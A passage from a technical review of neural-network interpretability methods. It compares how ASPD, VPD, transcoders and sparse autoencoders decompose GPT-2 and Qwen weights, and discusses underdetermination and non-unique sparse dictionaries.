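Sparsity favours the second column, as it does in ordinary absorption. ASPD would then report separate mechanisms for commas and question marks, although the network has only one for both. Deleting the "comma" component from the weights would also destroy the response to question marks. The mistake would show up under the any-combination rule, because restoring the question-mark component on a comma doubles the output.

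Cao and colleagues use a Matryoshka loss for the residual stream, which should help preserve the general latent. On GPT-2's matrix, the nested sizes run from 1,536 to 24,576. However, the choice of nested sizes, and any hedging they cause, then affects the decomposition of the weights. The order from broad to narrow also comes from what the residual stream contains, which may include distinctions that the matrix ignores. Cao and colleagues assume that a latent the matrix doesn't use will get a component with small weights, which is true for c and q in the first column but not for the two latents in the second.

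They don't vary the number of components, so there is no equivalent of VPD's capacity test. Their redundancy measure can't replace it, because it counts the distinct tokens that two components share. The comma and question-mark components share none, so a split like this one would get a perfect score.

In the name circuit, some components seem too coarse and others too finely split. One component in layer 5 responds to tokens after any name, although Cao and colleagues had hoped for one specific to "John". They suggest that using more components might bring out finer distinctions. They also found many components for "token after a name", only a few of which mattered, and mention feature splitting as a possible reason. A larger dictionary could produce both more of the missing distinctions and more near-duplicates, as in an ordinary SAE.

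Cao and colleagues tested a simplified any-combination rule on the transcoder baseline, but not on ASPD itself. The rule randomly kept or fully removed each component, without searching for the worst combination. Intruder detection fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen, probably in part because the baseline relies on its gates to turn off overlapping components. The GPT-2 matrix has a rank of at most 768, with 32 components for every dimension, and the rule requires that restoring the inactive ones does no harm. Poor tuning may also have contributed.

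On all three models, dropping the rule from VPD with the added output loss made single-latent edits less focused, but even with the rule they were not much better than random. Cao and colleagues still think the rule could be valuable, but they aren't sure that components satisfying it can be found in large models. They leave adapting it to ASPD for future work.

### Do activations settle what the weights leave open?

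Bushnaq and colleagues put more trust in the network's architecture. A researcher using a transcoder has to guess the form of the computation in advance. Parameter decomposition avoids this guess because any combination of its components is a set of weights the original network could have had.

This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' claim that the weights have many decompositions. The pieces of UVᵀ and those of (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ) both have the network's form, so the architecture gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But VPD doesn't rely on the weights alone, so the underdetermination argument is stronger against methods that do, such as SVD.

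The disagreement is about which evidence we should use to choose between decompositions. VPD uses how removing components affects the final output, while ASPD uses the sparse structure of the activations and the output of one matrix. The low agreement between VPD runs suggests that its evidence doesn't narrow the choice much. Cao and colleagues don't compare ASPD runs with different seeds, so we don't know whether ASPD's evidence narrows it more.

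There is a theoretical reason for doubt, because sparse descriptions of activations aren't unique either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for data that vary along only one direction. Let every activation be a multiple of a unit vector e, and let w be any unit vector perpendicular to e. A dictionary can contain the two latents

d₁ = cos θ · e + sin θ · w

d₂ = cos θ · e − sin θ · w

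Equal amounts of d₁ and d₂ rebuild any positive multiple of e exactly, because the parts along w cancel. Two more latents pointing the opposite way rebuild the negative multiples. This works for every angle θ below 90° and every choice of w. At θ = 80°, two dictionaries with perpendicular choices of w both have zero error, but the similarity between their latents is only 0.03. At the same angle, removing d₁ or d₂ produces a squared error more than eight times as large as removing the whole activation, so a large effect from removing a latent doesn't show that its direction is meaningful.

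The example depends on allowing at least two active latents when one would be enough. An L1 penalty would favour a single latent along e, and real activations vary in many directions, which leaves less room for wasteful pairs. But the same problem could affect ASPD. For any θ and w, d₁ and d₂ are active on the same inputs, so they switch on the same components. ASPD could therefore return identical weight components and pair them with unrelated directions in the activations.

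In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) start with trained SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and infer each latent's role from the model's weights, without activation data. They check their conclusions by removing latents. This method can show how the network uses a latent, but the SAE has already fixed the granularity.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead look for circuits in a sparse decomposition of the weights, to avoid the computation needed to learn a separate sparse representation. Cao and colleagues consider the resulting parts hard to interpret.

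*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) describes a new kind of network, which is the method most similar to ASPD. For each input, every layer infers a sparse code that selects a few rank-one pieces of weight and determines the message to the next layer. If the code can select at most k pieces, the weight matrix for that input has rank at most k, however many pieces the layer has. The link between codes and weights is part of the network's computation, whereas ASPD adds its gates afterwards. But the designer still chooses how many pieces each layer has, and the link exists only in networks built this way.
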